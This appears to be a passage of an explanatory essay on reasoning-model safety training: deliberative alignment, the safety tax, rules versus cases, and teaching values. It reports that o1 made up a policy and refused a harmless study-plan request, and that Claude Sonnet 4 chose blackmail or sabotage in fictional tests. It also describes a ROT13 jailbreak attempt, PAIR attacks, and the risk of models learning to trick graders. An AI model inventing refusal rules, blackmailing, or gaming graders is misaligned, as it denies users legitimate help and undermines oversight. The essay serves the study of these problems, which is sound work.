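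Some proof systems do prescribe a method, but mainly to make the attempts less alike. Moshkov and colleagues, for example, gave their models eight different prompts, including one that asked for smaller results first and another that asked for a search for counterexamples. A bad prompt could spoil only the attempts that used it.

The usual baseline, in which the model is free to choose the form of its reasoning, also isn't a meaningful comparison when the user has asked for a proof. A model that answers "all even numbers" without an argument hasn't done the task more accurately than one that tries to prove it and fails. For someone who needs only the answer, requiring a proof could still be a serious distraction.

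Even for proofs, ordinary language has been easier for models than formal languages such as Lean. At IMO 2024, Google DeepMind's systems relied on experts to translate the problems into formal languages, took two to three days and fell one point short of gold. A year later, its newer system reached gold in ordinary language. The models had also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using Lean. But in May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models couldn't reliably use Lean on difficult research problems, even though the best one answered 74% of research-level questions.

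That drawback may shrink as models become fluent in Lean. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results, because partial formal proofs let it test ideas. Anthropic gives no measurements, so this only suggests that the strict form can help with exploration when the model chooses to use it.

A Lean proof can also be almost useless to a human reader. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the Fermat proof, Claude called the code "Not readable as mathematics". The published files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat statements from other files. Anthropic expects mathematicians to publish formal proofs alongside explanations for people, a division of labour much like the one between solver and translator. Lean would verify the theorem, but someone would still have to check that the explanation describes the same proof.

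## Reasoning from a written safety policy

Lean can check a proof because its rules are exact, but companies write their safety policies in ordinary language, and no program can decide whether every response complies. Some developers therefore train models to recall the policy and reason from it before they answer. They do this to make the model's behaviour more reliable, not to improve its mathematical skill. OpenAI's first model trained this way refused more harmful requests than an earlier model without refusing more harmless ones. But cruder safety training that uses short, fixed refusals can badly damage a reasoning model's accuracy.

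### Learning the rules, then removing them

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. In earlier safety training, developers used written rules only to label or score example responses, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules themselves, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
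2. It gives this model requests together with the rules for each category of request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then a response. A judge model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and responses. The model now has to produce the relevant rules from memory.
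4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and a judge that can see the rules scores the responses.

OpenAI's example is a user who asks for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find the owner. The user wrote the request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. In step 2, the model would be shown the rules on illicit behaviour with a request like this, but after step 3 it would have to recall them. In the reasoning OpenAI published from the finished o1, the model decodes the message and notes that running such a site may be legal but that hiding from the police suggests a crime. It then checks this against the policy, identifies the cipher as a trick and refuses.

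The judge in step 4 never sees the chain of thought. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explains that rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to trick the grader, which would be another case of superficial compliance. The method therefore supervises the reasoning through demonstrations and the responses through rewards.

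With this choice, the model can get as much reward for a refusal based on a rule it made up as for one that cites the right rule, which is the usual drawback of outcome supervision.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

The o1 system card, a report on safety tests, compares o1 with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). One of the tests, XSTest, includes harmless requests that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

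| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set: safe responses | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, harder set: safe responses | 71.3% | 92% |
| Harmless requests, standard set: answered | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless requests, XSTest: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Requests with images: safe responses | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

o1 did better than GPT-4o on both harmful and harmless text requests, so it wasn't safer there just because it refused more. With images, it answered twice as many harmless requests but also gave slightly more unsafe responses. GPT-4o isn't a fair baseline, though, because it isn't a reasoning model and differs from o1 in many other ways.

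OpenAI also ran ablations, which are tests that leave out part of a method. According to the original paper's introduction, reproduced in *LLMs之o3*, process supervision gives the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety. Leaving out one stage can't separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of reasoning about them, because the rules influence both stages.

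### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training made reasoning models worse at mathematics and science. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, making five passes through the data. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which had the same short thought before every refusal, and a sample from SafeChain, which had long chains of thought.

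| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. The long examples lowered accuracy by 7 points on average and only halved the share of harmful answers. That drop in accuracy is also less certain, because the losses of 3 problems on AIME and 14 questions on GPQA could each be chance, though the loss of 21 problems on MATH500 probably isn't.

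Two other reasoning models built on the same base model gave similar results with short refusals, losing about 15 points each on GPQA. With the long examples, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost only 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest it lost so little because the examples, written by another DeepSeek model, were close to its own style. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points with the long examples and became no safer.

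*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ the original model's parameters and θ its parameters after safety training. By this definition, s1.1-32B paid 30.9 points for the short refusals. But part of that loss may have nothing to do with safety. A model that sees the same brief thought 5,000 times may learn to think briefly about everything. To check, researchers could fine-tune a copy on short, fixed thoughts about harmless questions.

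The safety tax also varies with the training. *STAR-1* (2025) adapted deliberative alignment by giving DeepSeek-R1 a safety policy for each of eight categories and having it write the training examples. Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these examples improved safety by 40% on average across four tests and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1% across five reasoning tests. This loss was smaller than in *Safety Tax*, but the models and tests also differed, so the policies may not explain it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain the harm from DirectRefusal. It also cites a method that protects the parameters most important for reasoning.

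### Rule lists, cases and short refusals

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a detailed list of rules with a short rule and example cases. A case can show how context matters. For instance, a rule against writing cyberattacks would stop a model from helping a teacher who runs a practice website for students to attack.

They tested the two forms first in the prompt and then in 500 fine-tuning examples that the models saw without rules. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded under PAIR, an automated attack that searches for wording that gets past a model's refusals. Of the models tested, only Deepthought is a reasoning model.

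| Condition | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions or training | 44.4% | 33.6% | 84.0% |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72.2% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuned on short refusals | 37.1% | not reported | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | not reported | 79.9% |
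| Fine-tuned on reasoning from cases | 30.5% | not reported | 78.6% |

The prompt to reason from rules made the two LLaMA models easier to attack but protected the reasoning model, Deepthought. This is the opposite of expertise reversal, although Deepthought had more room to improve. All three models became less helpful on harmless requests when the prompt included the detailed rules. Jin and colleagues suspect that the rules make the models focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

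The cases did better than the detailed rules in every row, but often only slightly. They also came with a much shorter rule, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding cases or cutting the rules caused the improvement.

Training on short refusals protected Deepthought far better than training on either kind of reasoned example. That is surprising, because *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) cites many studies in which training on refusals failed against unfamiliar attacks. Deepthought may simply have refused more requests of every kind. Jin and colleagues report that short refusals greatly reduced helpfulness, while the reasoned examples reduced it less. The reasoned examples may also have been too few to teach Deepthought the rules, since the rules worked much better when the prompt included them.

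### Teaching the reasons behind behaviour

Anthropic tested whether models behave better in new situations if they learn why an action is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with fictional scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%.

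The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt and removed the instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The responses discussed ethics and values more often instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did equally well even though it looked nothing like the tests. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The reasoning in these datasets was the explanation that users see, because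 the researchers had switched off the separate chain of thought.

In an experiment that controlled the examples more tightly, Anthropic trained models on documents that explained different values, then fine-tuned all of them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed preferences about unfamiliar subjects, such as art and transport, that matched the values in its own documents. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention both. Documents that explained the values behind rules also worked better than lists of rules.

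The same pattern appeared in small models with 4 billion parameters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared training on examples alone with training that included the reason for a behaviour. One of its three experiments used a layout rule and tested whether a model that learned to box its answers in mathematics would also box them elsewhere. Including the reason helped the behaviour carry over.

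Anthropic applies this idea to the current Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* includes a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains what Claude should weigh up, so that Claude could work out the rules itself and handle situations they don't cover. Models still benefit from examples as well as reasons. In the cheese experiment, models that had only read the documents generalised worse than those that also had the examples, and Kutasov and colleagues found that combining the two worked best.

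### Reciting a policy without applying it

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about its constitution might memorise the text without internalising it. A model can also know a rule and fail to notice that it applies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 cited the rule on weapons and refused when the request sounded suspicious, but gave the details when it sounded like an engineering exercise.

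The opposite mistake is to apply a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI had another model check about 102,000 responses by an early version of o1 to artificial prompts. It found 91 (0.09%) in which o1 had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university. o1 followed the procedure of consulting a policy but used the wrong one. It reasoned that the request might count as cheating, called it "doping" and refused.

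Training a model to follow its own stated rules doesn't ensure that it will apply them to new requests. *Self-CTRL* (2026) found that after such training, a predictor that hadn't seen the rules predicted the model's behaviour more accurately (78.5%, up from 73.0%). Many of the rules were vague, so the model could satisfy them by behaving in a generally acceptable way. The paper adds that the model may have followed its rules on the training prompts but not on new ones.

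For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the policy-based reasoning but changed what it rewarded. Reinforcement learning had previously depended on whether the model was right to refuse. The new reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1, and as before the graders see only the request and the final response. A detailed answer that is helpful but dangerous might score 1 × 0 = 0, a blunt refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe overview 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model therefore has a reason to look for something safe to say, even when it can't tell what the user intends.

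Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one with the new training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The newly trained model was safer when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts it was about as safe as the other model, but its safe responses were more than 1 point more helpful on a 4-point scale. Since o3 already reasoned about policy, these gains seem to come from what the model was trained to do, not from the procedure of consulting a policy.

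### The procedure or the rules

Even a model that can fill in a missing line of algebra can't deduce which requests a company has decided to refuse. Examples that cite the policy supply that knowledge, much as the worked programs supplied missing formulas. Reasoning skill doesn't make up for the lack of such examples. In *Safety Tax*, reasoning training without safety data raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

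*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) attributes more of models' safety to reasoning, because the three safest of the 32 models it compared were all reasoning models. But two were from OpenAI, so the company's safety training could also explain the result. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that both matter, since the same list of rules protected the reasoning model but made the others easier to attack. However, their prompt added the rules and an instruction to reason together. A cleaner test would teach two copies of a model the same rules and let only one reason before answering.

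Knowing a policy's rules and reasoning from them does not make the rules good. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi argues that the method helps a model with the right aims avoid mistakes within a written framework, but helps a model with the wrong aims do the wrong thing. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour for GPT-5 because the old one made models refuse requests they could have answered safely in general terms. More careful reasoning from the old policy would have made models refuse those requests more consistently.
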